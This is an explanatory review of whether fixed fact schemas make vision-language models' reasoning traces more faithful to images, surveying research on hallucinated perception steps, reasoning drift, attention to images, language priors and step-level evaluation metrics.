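# Whether Grounded Fact Schemas Make the Reasoning of Vision-Language Models More Faithful

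## What a reasoning trace, a grounded step and a fact schema are

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images or video as input alongside text. People use VLMs to answer questions about photographs, read charts and documents, and operate software from screenshots. Many current VLMs write intermediate text before they answer, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought. The reasoning is free-form if nothing prescribes its structure beyond an instruction such as "think step by step". Free-form reasoning can go off topic and mention things the image does not show. One proposed remedy is to make the model state what the image shows in a fact schema, a fixed form with slots for objects, attributes, relations, counts and locations. Whether this makes reasoning more faithful depends partly on the meaning of "faithful", a word researchers use for at least two different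 properties.

### From pixels to a written trace

Qwen3-VL, a family of open VLMs from Alibaba, has a typical design. It combines a vision encoder, a small network called a merger, and a large language model, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). The encoder cuts the image into square patches and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each. The merger compresses every 2 × 2 block of these vectors into one visual token, a vector of the same length as those the language model uses for pieces of words. With patches 16 pixels on a side, an image of height H and width W becomes H × W / (16 × 16 × 4) tokens, or 784 for a picture of 896 × 896 pixels, as *VTCBench* (2025) calculates. Google's Gemma 3 is coarser, cutting a picture of that size into 4,096 patches and averaging them down to 256 tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026).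 A mug that spans a tenth of the picture in each direction therefore covers the area of about eight tokens in Qwen3-VL and fewer than three in Gemma 3, though each token also carries some information about its surroundings.

From here on the model treats the image much as it treats text. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains this for the older Qwen2.5-VL: the patch vectors take their place in the language model's context beside the word vectors, and the model attends to both as it writes. It writes one token at a time. For an image I, a question q and output tokens w₁ to wₙ,

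P(w₁, …, wₙ | I, q) = P(w₁ | I, q) × P(w₂ | I, q, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | I, q, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁).

The answer is the last few of these tokens. Every token depends on the text before it, so a false sentence early in the trace becomes part of the input for everything that follows. *See It, Say It, Sorted* (2026) points out that later steps can then be logically valid and still lead to a wrong answer. But the image also stays in the context until the end, so the answer tokens can draw on it directly, whatever the trace contains. Step-by-step prompting does not change how the model generates tokens. The survey *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a written trace is still the product of next-token prediction and may contain invented or after-the-fact justifications.

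### Three red mugs and a plate

Suppose a photograph shows a table with a blue plate on it, two red mugs left of the plate and one red mug right of it. The table holds nothing else. Someone asks: "How many red mugs are left of the plate?" A free-form trace might run like this:

> This looks like a breakfast table, perhaps in a café, where red mugs are popular. The light suggests early morning. In the middle is a blue plate with a silver spoon resting on the rim. I can see two red mugs on the left, close to the spoon's handle, and there is another one on the right. So the answer is two.

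The answer is correct, but the image contains no spoon. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) sorts the steps of such traces into two types. A perception step reports something read from the image, for example that the plate is blue. An inference step draws a conclusion from facts already stated, as the last sentence of the trace does. Only a perception step can match or fail to match the image, and one that the image does not support is a hallucinated step.

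Real sentences are harder to classify. "I can see two red mugs on the left" combines detection, colour, position and a count in one clause. *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting* (2025) defines counting as two operations, extracting the objects and then matching them to the class and attributes in the question, but notes that most VLMs handle it as a single end-to-end problem. The remark about the café is harder still, because one judge might call it a hallucination and another a harmless guess.

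A grounded step, in the narrow sense, is a perception step that also gives a location in the image, as a point or a bounding box (a rectangle around the object). Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Thinking with Visual Grounding* that ordinary traces leave these locations implicit, which makes the traces hard to verify and supervise. Many papers also use "grounded" loosely, for any statement that agrees with the image.

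A fact schema fixes the form of all these statements in advance. The one for photographs in *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) requires an identifier, a name, attributes and a box for every object, followed by relations between objects. Box coordinates run from 0 to 1000 across the image and down it. A similar record of the mug photograph would be:

| Identifier | Name | Attributes | Box (left, top, right, bottom) |
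|---|---|---|---|
| m1 | mug | red | 90, 420, 210, 580 |
| m2 | mug | red | 250, 400, 370, 560 |
| p1 | plate | blue | 430, 450, 640, 600 |
| m3 | mug | red | 720, 410, 840, 570 |

The relations are left_of(m1, p1), left_of(m2, p1) and left_of(p1, m3). The one remaining inference step is to find the red mugs to the left of p1, which are m1 and m2, so the answer is two. The notation varies between systems. *Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules from LLMs for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering* (2026) uses facts of the form has_attr(object, attribute, value) and has_rel(object, relation, object), while *Constraint-Anchored Reasoning Traces* (Cheng, Dai and Sun, 2026) places short assertions such as count(red_objects) = 3 between sentences of ordinary prose. A scene graph stores the same kind of content in a network, with objects as nodes and relations as links.

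Software can enforce such a format while the model writes by blocking any token that would break it. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* requires every field and allows no extra ones. This guarantees the form of a fact but not its truth. An entry for a silver spoon that isn't in the image would still be well formed if it had a plausible box on the rim of the plate, and detecting the error would require comparing the entry with the pixels. Relations have a similar weakness. A program can confirm left_of(m1, p1) from the boxes alone, because 210 is less than 430, but if the model has drawn the box for m1 in the wrong place, the program can still confirm a false relation.

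### Matching the image and determining the answer

Research on explaining language models usually defines faithfulness in relation to the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Applied to traces, this definition gives causal faithfulness, which means that the answer depends on what the trace says. Uppaal and colleagues measure visual faithfulness, which means that the trace's perception steps match the image. A trace can have either property without the other.

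Take a trace that lists the plate and the three mugs correctly and concludes "two". It is visually faithful. Now edit the list so that both left-hand mugs stand on the right, and let the model finish from there. If it still answers "two", the answer did not depend on the list. The model may have taken it straight from the image tokens, or from a language prior, meaning what it expects from text statistics alone. (A model that looked again and overruled the bad edit would behave in the same way, which complicates experiments of this kind.)

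Suppose a trace lists three red mugs to the left of the plate when the photograph shows only two, and the model answers "three". Correcting the list to two mugs changes the answer to "two", so the answer depends on the trace even though the original trace misdescribes the photograph.

Answer accuracy doesn't show whether a trace has either property. Uppaal and colleagues show cases in which a reasoning-trained VLM reached right answers through hallucinated steps, and one in which it described the image correctly but then reasoned to a wrong answer. The spoon trace is a case of hallucinated steps with a right answer, and a reader can't tell from the text whether its sentences affected the answer "two".

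Logical support is also easy to mistake for causal faithfulness. *EVA* (2026) sets two conditions on good visual reasoning: the evidence must come from the image, and it must support the answer. The mug table meets both. But facts can support an answer that the model reached in some other way, so logical support does not show that the answer depends on those facts. *EVA* describes a known problem in which models ignore or contradict evidence they have already acquired.

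Papers use these terms differently. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses "visual faithfulness" largely to mean whether the image crops inside a trace causally affect the answer. Some traces that Uppaal and colleagues would count as faithful would be unfaithful under this definition.

### Earlier systems with explicit steps

Visual question answering systems used explicit structure before VLMs wrote reasoning traces. Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues observed in *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (2015) that a question like "how many objects are to the left of the toaster?" may need several processing steps. Their system parsed the question's grammar and assembled a matching network from small trainable modules. One kind of module produced a heat map of where the mugs are, for example, while others shifted a heat map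 in some direction, merged two of them, or turned one into a count. The final answer also drew on a separate network that read only the question, partly because "brown" is a reasonable guess for the colour of a bear when the image is poor. The answer could therefore depend on information that bypassed the modules. In *Learning to Reason*, Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2017) replaced the off-the-shelf parser with a learned predictor of the layout. This cut errors by nearly half relative to the best attention-based systems on CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of simple solids.

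Yi, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Neural-Symbolic VQA*, completely separated seeing from reasoning. One set of networks converted the image into a table listing each object's shape, size, colour, material and 3D position. Another network translated the question into a program, and ordinary Python code ran the program on the table. The code had no access to the image, so the answer could come only from the facts in the table. After training on 270 annotated programs and then on questions and answers, the system scored 99.8% on CLEVR, where people score 92.6%. CLEVR suits this approach because a few columns can describe everything in a scene. Yi and colleagues also found that an earlier system tended to produce long, wrong programs that still gave the right answer.

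Module networks can also answer correctly when their intermediate steps are wrong. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) gave a module network the correct program for each of a set of true-or-false statements about pairs of photographs, then compared every module's output with boxes drawn by annotators. The network answered 71.2% of the statements correctly, but its intermediate outputs scored only 0.11 on F1, which penalises both missed and spurious boxes, out of an attainable maximum of 0.89. The training signal came from the final answer, so the modules could divide the work in ways that didn't match their labels. For example, a module labelled "find dogs" might return only the black dogs. Using a simpler counting module, adding training on labelled boxes and limiting how much of the sentence each module received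 raised the F1 score to 0.47, with accuracy at 68.7%. Most of the gain in faithfulness came from changing the input each module received and what the modules were trained on, while the program structure stayed the same.

Large language models then took over the writing of programs. In VisProg, the system that Gupta and Kembhavi (2022) present in *Visual Programming*, GPT-3 sees a question and some example programs, but no image, and writes a sequence of calls to vision tools. For the mugs it would be roughly:

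```
BOX0 = Loc(image=IMAGE, object='plate')
IMAGE0 = CropLeft(image=IMAGE, bbox=BOX0)
BOX1 = Loc(image=IMAGE0, object='red mug')
ANSWER0 = Count(bbox=BOX1)
```

VisProg scored 50.5% on a sample of GQA, a benchmark of multi-step questions about photographs, compared with 47.8% for the end-to-end model that it used as one of its tools. Its more lasting benefit may have been that its errors could be traced to particular steps. Gupta and Kembhavi did this by inspecting the intermediate outputs for about 100 questions, and found that wrong programs were the largest source of error, at 16% of the sample.

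Surís, Menon and Vondrick (2023), in *ViperGPT*, had a language model write unrestricted Python instead. To work out how many muffins each child can have, the program finds eight muffins and two children, then divides eight by two. They wrote that the approach "guarantees faithfulness by construction". That is nearly right for causal faithfulness, since the interpreter computes the result from the intermediate values, but the detector can still miss muffins. Some of their programs also end by passing a question to a language model, whose free text becomes the answer.

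*Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) returned to reasoning within a single kind of model. It tested models of under a billion parameters on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. A text-only model scored 81.63% when it answered directly and 69.32% when it wrote its rationale first. The task was then split between one model that wrote the rationale and another that read it and answered. Among 50 errors of the text-only version, 56% involved hallucinated rationales. In a question about two magnets, for example, the model wrote that south pole faced south pole and answered "repel", which follows from that false description, but the magnets attract. Adding image features to both stages corrected 60.7% of the hallucination errors and brought accuracy to 85.31%. These figures are mainly of historical interest, since a model without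 access to the picture can be expected to invent its contents, and today's VLMs are far larger. But the design has lasted, with the answering model receiving both the image and the rationale and able to use either.

### The claim under test

The strongest case for fact schemas begins with the fact that their statements can be checked. "Mugs stand around the plate" is too vague to be clearly false, whereas left_of(m2, p1) is either true or false, and a separate detector can test it. Cheng and colleagues argue that such checks matter because a model is unlikely to find its own error by rereading its prose. Each fact can also be false independently of the others, so a checker can identify the false one and keep the rest.

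A schema also leaves less room for invention. It has no slot for the café or the morning light. It has one for a spoon, but the model must supply a box to mention it, and anyone can check what is inside the box. The schema also helps keep the trace relevant, because the question about the mugs asks for a class, a colour and a relation, and a trace that consists of these has little opportunity to drift. *Explain Before You Answer* (Ke, Hsu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of this field, argues more broadly that explicit steps tied to visual evidence should reduce both hallucination and reliance on language priors.

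Most of this argument concerns visual faithfulness. The 2018 system of Yi and colleagues was causally faithful by design, because the code that produced the answer could read only the table of objects. A VLM that writes the same table into its trace can still draw on the image tokens, the question and its language priors when it answers, and the format doesn't force it to use the table.

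## Why free-form reasoning about images drifts and invents details

Asking a VLM to reason step by step improves its answers to some questions about images and worsens its answers to others. In *Look Light, Think Heavy*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 14 ordinary models do 12 kinds of task, first answering directly and then after writing a reasoning trace. With a trace, average scores fell by 4.6 points on locating an object from a description, 4.8 on counting objects and 3.3 on questions that combine a picture with general knowledge. They rose by 6.1 points on mathematics, 2.9 on science and 4.9 on questions about several images. On logic and algorithmic puzzles, larger models tended to score higher with a trace, while smaller ones often scored lower.

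Free-form reasoning helps mostly on tasks that can be solved largely in text. A geometry problem, for example, may require reading the diagram once and then doing a lot of algebra. With several images, models tended to describe each one and then reason from the descriptions, which is an informal version of stating the facts first. Counting requires little reasoning after looking at the image, so extra sentences mainly add chances for error.

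Sinha, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, also found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered visual questions less accurately when it wrote out its reasoning. Its accuracy fell from 83.4% to 79.2% on charts and from 70.8% to 67.0% on CV-Bench, which tests fine visual detail, but by only half a percentage point on CLEVR, which uses images of computer-generated solids.

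Training models to write long traces can change these results. Jin and colleagues also tested eight such models and compared six of them with their original versions. Five open models gained little overall, perhaps because this training consisted largely of mathematics problems, but Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash-Thinking gained on many reasoning tasks, including 24.7 points on algorithmic puzzles. All of these models are well behind the current frontier, so the exact sizes of the gains matter less than how they differ between tasks.

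### Visual thinking drift

*When Thinking Drifts* (Luo, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of the losses. It compares several models' scores on ten video benchmarks with and without a reasoning trace. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored lower with a trace on eight of the ten, and its 3B version scored lower on nine. GPT-4o, a much stronger model, scored higher with a trace on seven. Its score on VSI-Bench, a test of spatial layout, rose from 27.8% to 45.3%.

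The prompt may account for part of the loss. It told the models to think like "a human pondering deeply" and suggested expressions such as "wait" and "Hmm", which encouraged rambling. A terser prompt might have led to a smaller loss.

The effect of traces also varied by question. Across 20 subtasks of one benchmark, they hurt performance on quick judgements such as spotting a scene change, but helped with counting movements or actions. In Jin and colleagues' tests, however, traces hurt performance on counting objects. Traces may help more with counting events in a video because the events occur one after another, so the model can use the trace to keep track of them.

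Luo and colleagues read through wrong traces and found that many made valid arguments from details that the video did not contain, or from one part of it in isolation. They call this visual thinking drift. In one clip, a hand bends a flat piece of paper, and the question is whether the hand is bending or straightening it. The untrained Qwen model described the paper as bent, inferred that the hand was about to straighten it, and chose "straightening".

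Luo and colleagues explain drift by splitting the score for each next token c_t of a trace, given a question q, a video v and the tokens so far, into two parts:

P(c_t | c₁, …, c_t₋₁, q, v) ∝ exp(h_text · W_lang + h_video · W_vis).

Here h_text and h_video are vectors that represent the text so far and the video, and the two W terms are weights that turn them into scores for every possible next token. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the text term acts like a prior in Bayes' rule and the video term like the likelihood of the visual evidence. Suppose the model is describing the mug photograph and has written "a blue plate with a silver". The text gives "spoon" a score of 4 and "rim" a score of 2, while the image gives them 0 and 1. The totals are 4 and 3, so the model is e, or about 2.7, times as likely to write "spoon" as "rim", even though the image gives "rim" the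 higher score.

Luo and colleagues argue that the language weights are much larger in practice, and that the visual part weakens further as the model attends more to its own text. They also calculate how the chance of an error grows with length. If each step is wrong with probability ε, a trace of T steps is error-free with probability (1 − ε)^T, which is about 1 − Tε when Tε is small. At a 2% error rate per step, a 10-step trace is entirely correct 82% of the time and a 50-step trace 36% of the time.

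This is a useful sketch of how drift could happen, but a real transformer mixes text and image in every layer, and its errors are not independent. The video tokens also remain in context, where later tokens can attend to them. Luo and colleagues therefore seem to go too far when they argue that recovery from a false detail is nearly impossible because the model has no mechanism for going back to verify the video. They also found that sampling 20 traces and taking the majority answer raised accuracy in most cases. Much of the drift therefore varies between attempts, so a fixed misreading of the video can't explain all of it.

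### Rewarding traces that cite visual evidence

If drift occurs because nothing in training links the trace to the video, adding that link should reduce it. Luo and colleagues tested this with a visual evidence reward. A larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, first received each training video with its question and correct answer, and listed the visual details that supported the answer. The model under training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, learned from example traces and then went through 2,000 rounds of reinforcement learning. In each round it wrote eight responses to a question. A text-only judge, Llama-3.1-70B, scored each trace 1 if it used facts from the list and 0 otherwise. A trace with a score of 1 and a correct answer earned a bonus of 0.3.

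The training method, GRPO, turns each reward rᵢ into an advantage relative to its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r).

Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and that three of the eight responses are correct with evidence, two are correct without it, and three are wrong. The advantages for these three groups are about 0.96, 0.45 and −1.27. Training reinforces the first group most strongly, but it also reinforces correct answers without evidence to a lesser degree. Two smaller rewards, for format and for a length of 320 to 512 tokens, also applied.

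The resulting model, Video-VER, scored higher than the original model on all ten benchmarks when both wrote reasoning traces. The table also gives scores for the original model answering directly and for Video-R1, an earlier reasoning model of the same size whose training data Luo and colleagues reused.

| Benchmark | Original, direct | Original, with trace | Video-VER, with trace | Video-R1, with trace |
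|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVBench | 63.6 | 59.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| Video-MME | 59.2 | 54.7 | 59.3 | 59.3 |
| VideoMMMU | 47.3 | 47.8 | 52.7 | 52.3 |
| MMVU | 64.2 | 60.5 | 65.1 | 63.8 |
| VideoHallucer | 51.8 | 44.1 | 53.1 | 44.2 |
| EventHallusion | 64.5 | 67.3 | 70.0 | 51.4 |
| VSI-Bench | 32.3 | 31.4 | 34.6 | 35.8 |
| TempCompass | 73.7 | 71.3 | 74.0 | 73.2 |
| TVBench | 52.2 | 49.9 | 52.8 | 52.4 |
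| Vinoground (group score) | 14.8 | 12.8 | 14.4 | 9.4 |

The average gain over the original model is 4.0 points when the original reasons step by step. But the original scored 2.4 points higher on average when it answered directly, so over half of the gain recovers what step-by-step prompting had lost. The improvement over the original's direct answers is about 1.7 points, mostly from VideoMMMU, EventHallusion and VSI-Bench.

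Video-R1 is the more informative comparison because it was also trained to reason about video. On seven benchmarks, Video-VER and Video-R1 score within 1.3 points of each other. Video-VER leads by much more on the two hallucination tests (8.9 and 18.6 points) and on Vinoground, which tests the order of events. This pattern is consistent with the reward mainly reducing invented content, although the models' training also differed in other ways.

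Tailoring the evidence to each question mattered less. Replacing the lists written for each question with general video captions changed scores by at most 0.8 points, and the lists scored higher on nine benchmarks.

The judge never sees the video, and a trace can earn the reward's bonus by citing one listed fact even if its other sentences are false. Luo and colleagues show examples of better traces, but their quantitative results cover only the answers, so the results are stronger evidence of improved accuracy than of visual faithfulness.

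### Falling attention to the image

When a transformer generates a token, it distributes attention weights over everything in its context, and several groups have measured the image's share. Jin and colleagues found that this share fell as reasoning traces grew longer in Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, a VLM trained for reasoning. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (Ma, Suo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in another such model, R1-Onevision-7B, the image received less than 4% of the answer tokens' combined attention to the image and the trace.

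Some decline in the image's share of attention is inevitable as the text grows. If attention were spread evenly, 784 image tokens would receive 89% of it beside 100 text tokens and 28% beside 2,000, with no change in the model's behaviour. A low share also doesn't prove that the model has stopped using the image, because earlier tokens may already have carried the relevant details into the text. Sinha and colleagues accept that attention alone does not establish faithfulness.

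The models' written reasoning shows a similar decline. Jin and colleagues cut traces into ten equal parts and had GPT-4.1 mark where a model reconsidered its reading of the image or its reasoning. Models reconsidered their reasoning most often near the middle of a trace, but they reconsidered the image steadily less often as the trace went on. When Jin and colleagues covered crucial parts of the image with a mosaic, models reconsidered both more often but still seldom declined to answer.

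Even when a model expresses doubt, it may not look at the image again. *Cognitive Pivot Points and Visual Anchoring* (Qian, Ma et al., 2026) shows a trace in which attention to the image stays low even as the model writes "Let me check". In the paper's sample, models reconsidered without prompting in only 4 of 63 cases. When prompted, they reconsidered more often but corrected the error in only 8 of 72 cases.

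All of this evidence is correlational, but Ma and colleagues tested an intervention. They applied PAI, an existing method that steers attention towards the image, to selected passages in PixelReasoner-7B's traces. When the model was asked for detailed image descriptions, this reduced CHAIR_S, roughly the share of descriptions that mention an object the image doesn't contain, from 22.0% to 19.6%. Attention therefore seems to have some causal effect, but most of the hallucinations remained.

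### Language priors

A language prior should be easiest to see when the image is removed partway through a trace. Sinha and colleagues did roughly this by replacing the image with a blank one at each point in a trace, keeping the text, and measuring how far the log-probability of the correct answer fell. On charts, it fell by an average of 0.97 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B but only 0.06 for the 3B version, whose confidence hardly depended on the chart at that stage.

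Sinha and colleagues take low values to mean that a model relies on textual priors. But a model that used its own trace properly would also score low if its trace already contained the relevant numbers from the chart, because it would have less need for the chart itself. The blank-image test shows that the answer depended little on the pixels once the trace was written, but not whether the model relied on its trace or on a prior.

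*See It, Say It, Sorted* uses a second VLM to inspect the image when the model is uncertain about its next token. The second VLM adds a short observation to the text, which influences later tokens. This raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 37.0% to 47.9% on TreeBench, a set of demanding questions about details in photographs. Scores on reading text rose from 27.9% to 54.4%, but scores on perspective questions did not improve. Written evidence can evidently counteract a poor continuation, but the second model also contributes its own perception, so the gain doesn't measure the strength of the language prior alone.

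### Associations and turning points

Ma and colleagues divided reasoning traces into ordinary steps and associative ones, in which the model moves from what it sees to what usually goes with it. (The remark about the café in the mug trace would be associative.) GPT-5 proposed the labels and three annotators checked them. Associative steps contained hallucinations about five times as often as ordinary ones.

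To find such steps automatically, Ma and colleagues pass the model's internal representation of each image token through its output layer, which gives a probability pᵢ that the word in question fits image token i. They then compute a "visual entropy" over all m image tokens:

E = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_m log p_m) / log m.

The method assumes that a word's entropy should be low when the word has a clear source in the image and high when it has no particular source. When E exceeds 0.5, the method multiplies each candidate word's probability by exp(−0.75 × E), so a word with an entropy of 1 keeps about 47% of its original weight and a word with an entropy of 0 keeps all of it.

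The most useful experiment here compares corrections to different kinds of reasoning steps. In PixelReasoner-7B, correcting only the associative steps cut the hallucination rate (CHAIR_S) from 22.0% to 15.4% and raised accuracy on MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems, from 62.6% to 64.0%. Correcting only the ordinary steps left the hallucination rate almost unchanged, at 21.8%. Correcting all steps cut it to 16.1% but lowered MathVista accuracy to 61.4%. Associative passages are thus a cause of hallucination in these models as well as a symptom. However, the method selects these passages by the same entropy score that it then reduces, so strictly, the causal result applies only to high-entropy passages.

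The evidence that false details in a reasoning trace cause errors in the answer is weaker. Ma and colleagues found a correlation above 0.96 between hallucination rates in traces and in answers, and concluded that false details spread from the trace to the answer. But a model that misreads an image could make the same mistake in both, even if the trace doesn't influence the answer.

Qian and colleagues use a different kind of entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token:

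H = −Σ p(w) log p(w), summed over every token w in the vocabulary.

The error rate tends to rise at words such as "However" and "Therefore". In a sample of everyday scenes and mathematics problems, Qian and colleagues report that over 70% of errors came just after such uncertain transitions, and that the error rate around these words was three times the rate in plain description. True and false tokens differed most in layers 11 to 20, where the false ones had weaker and more scattered attention to the image. But hard questions may produce both hesitation and mistakes, so these figures don't show that the transition itself causes the error.

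### Answers chosen before the reasoning

A model may also arrive at an answer first and then generate a trace that fits it. Sinha and colleagues tested for this by interrupting traces at successive points, adding the words "Therefore the answer is", and measuring the probability of the correct answer. On one chart question, Qwen2.5-VL-3B already gave the correct answer a high probability before the reasoning began, whereas in the 7B version the probability rose gradually.

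The summary score is an average over the reasoning trace, with the probability of a meaningless padding token as the baseline. A higher score means the model commits to an answer earlier. On charts, scores ranged from 0.94 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B to 0.24 for InternVL3.5-8B, and larger models generally committed later.

Early commitment is only loosely related to accuracy. InternVL3.5-4B committed early, at 0.89, and answered 82.2% of the chart questions correctly, while the 12B version of Gemma committed much later, at 0.41, and answered 78.5% correctly. The measure also tracks confidence in the *correct* answer, and a model that can read a bar's height at a glance has good reason to be confident from the start. Early commitment is therefore better evidence of low causal faithfulness than of hallucination, because the reasoning trace has little effect on an answer that is already fixed.

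Sinha and colleagues then added two terms to the usual fine-tuning loss, one that penalises early confidence and one that rewards attention to the image during the trace. Models trained this way answered more accurately after reasoning than models with ordinary fine-tuning. That supports early commitment and inattention to the image as joint causes, but the full method changes both, so the gain can't be attributed to later commitment alone.

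### Misreading in current models

Strictly speaking, drift happens when a reasoning trace leads a model away from something it could have seen in the image. Recent tests of frontier models mostly show a simpler problem, where the model misreads the image in the first place.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) contains 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated runs and close variants. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less on visual perception than on text and symbolic tasks. Each group of questions began with one that some recent model had failed, so the 73% applies to known weak spots,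 not everyday use.

Other tests from late 2026 support the main point. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 failures from 24 models on visual intuition tasks. It attributed 53% to perception, 41% to inference about what the image implies but doesn't show, and only 5% to abstract reasoning. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), all eight models in the first round failed the same 61.8% of counting questions. That round came before the addition of GPT-6 Astra, which now leads on 11 of the benchmark's 21 visual abilities.

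Spatial tasks give more direct evidence. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested models on interactive CAPTCHAs. GPT-6 Astra failed 97 of 375 attempts and Gemini 4 Argon failed 153. Misreading the screenshot, most often by misjudging depth, caused 57.1% of frontier models' failures. Even on puzzles that required mentally rotating, folding or cutting an object, 35 of 63 failures began with a misread scene. Fresh screenshots didn't solve the problem because the models also misread the results of their own actions.

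### What a fact schema could change

A schema addresses associative passages most directly, since it has no slot for asides. Ma and colleagues' results suggest that this should reduce hallucination. They also suggest that the choice of which steps to replace matters, because restricting ordinary steps along with associative ones lowered accuracy somewhat in mathematics. Using a schema for perception steps and free text for inference steps would fit that evidence better than using a schema for everything.

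A fact schema could also help with fading attention, since a short table puts fewer tokens between the image and the answer than a page of prose does. Its effect on language priors is less certain, because the model can still fill a colour slot with the most common colour for that object. A schema also doesn't prevent early commitment, since a model that has already settled on the answer "two" can list two mugs to match.

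Misreading is the hardest case, because a model that misreads the image will enter the wrong facts in the schema. *Lost in the Grid* (2026), which presented the same puzzle boards as images and as text, suggests how much correct facts would help. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking solved 46.7% of mazes from images and 84.4% from text. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, it solved 5.8% of boards from images and 32.4% from text. The text versions are in effect perfectly completed schemas, whereas a VLM that writes its own schema must first get the facts from the image.

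## How unsupported steps are counted

To find out whether a fact schema reduces hallucinated steps, researchers have to count them. They split a trace into steps, pick out the perception steps, and compare each with the image. This is slow by hand, so most recent studies use a judge model, a second and usually stronger model that labels or scores the trace.

### From a trace to a rate

Uppaal and colleagues use a simple version. Their judge, Claude Sonnet 4, receives the image, the question and the trace. It writes a short description of the image, then labels each sentence of the trace as perception or inference. Only perception sentences get a second label, faithful or unfaithful. The Unfaithful Perception Rate (UPR) is then

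UPR = unfaithful perception sentences / all perception sentences.

In one example, the task is to tell from a diagram which of two solutions has more solute particles. The trace has four sentences: a plan to compare the numbers, a count of five particles in solution A, a count of four in solution B, and the conclusion that A has more. The two counts are the perception steps, and one of them is wrong, so this trace would have a UPR of 50%.

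The published rates pool all the sentences in a dataset, so long traces count more. Suppose one trace has ten perception sentences, eight of them false, and nine other traces have two each, all true. The UPR is 8/28, or 29%, even though nine of the ten traces have no false perception sentences. In a sample of real traces that people checked, the average was 0.6 unfaithful steps per trace, but one trace had eight.

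The UPR also depends on which steps the judge counts as perception. In the mug trace with the invented spoon, two sentences clearly describe the picture, and both mention the spoon, so the UPR is 100%. If the judge also counts the remarks about the café and the morning light as perception, and accepts them as supported, the UPR falls to 50%. *MM-THEBench* (2026) adds a third type of step, knowledge, for outside facts the model brings in. With only perception and inference to choose from, a judge would normally label a false outside fact as inference, and the UPR would not include it.

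Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, count individual claims. Their Step Grounding Rate (SGR) averages the share of supported claims over all N steps:

SGR = (1/N) × Σ (supported claims in step i / all claims in step i).

The sentence about the plate scores 1/2, because the plate is real and the spoon isn't. The sentence about the mugs scores 2/3, because it places the three mugs correctly but puts two of them near the spoon. The SGR over these two steps is about 58%, while the UPR for the same text was 100%.

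A fair comparison between free-form traces and fact schemas has to break both into claims of the same size. Otherwise, rewriting one partly false sentence as four true table entries and one false one lowers the error rate from 100% to 20% without correcting anything.

### Agreement between judges and people

Uppaal and colleagues tested several judges on 300 questions from mathematics, science and general academic subjects. ThinkLite-VL, a 7B model trained to reason, wrote the reasoning traces. Two annotators from the research team counted the perception steps and unfaithful steps in each trace. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of ratings match perfectly.

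Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.93 for perception steps and 0.69 for unfaithful steps. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model, did about as well, at 0.94 and 0.66, while the older LLaVA-NeXT scored only 0.54 and 0.45. Splitting a trace is evidently easier for a good judge than deciding whether a step is true. On the science questions, Claude Sonnet 4's agreement on whether steps were true fell to 0.56.

Even these figures may overstate the judge's accuracy, because the annotators reported only totals for each trace. A judge that flagged the wrong sentence could still match their totals exactly.

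### Repairing flagged steps

The same group built a repair method that needs no training. A detector, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, finds the first perception step in the trace that misdescribes something relevant to the question. The original model is then told that this sentence is wrong and gets up to three attempts to rewrite it. Once the detector accepts the new sentence or the attempts run out, the model continues reasoning from there and the process repeats.

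The table gives results on three multiple-choice tests of perception, in per cent.

| Model | Test | UPR before | UPR after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkLite-VL | MMEvalPro | 13.4 | 4.8 | 78.7 | 82.8 |
| ThinkLite-VL | HallusionBench | 22.0 | 7.9 | 55.3 | 64.3 |
| ThinkLite-VL | MMVP | 8.4 | 1.7 | 35.0 | 39.7 |
| OpenVLThinker | MMVP | 11.8 | 2.3 | 50.7 | 47.7 |
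| Ocean-R1 | MMVP | 8.2 | 1.4 | 41.3 | 41.7 |
| MM-Eureka | MMVP | 6.9 | 3.1 | 30.7 | 37.3 |

The UPR fell by more than half every time. Accuracy usually rose too, but fewer hallucinated steps did not guarantee better answers. OpenVLThinker's accuracy fell by 3 points, and the choice of detector also mattered. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the detector, ThinkLite-VL's UPR on MMVP fell to 2.1%, almost as low as with Claude, but its accuracy dropped to 32.0%, below where it started. MMVP has only 300 questions, so small differences mean little, but the two repairs differed in accuracy by 7.7 points.

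Some of the gain may also come from the detector's own knowledge. If a question has two options and the flagged sentence states one of them, telling the model that the sentence is wrong nearly gives away the answer.

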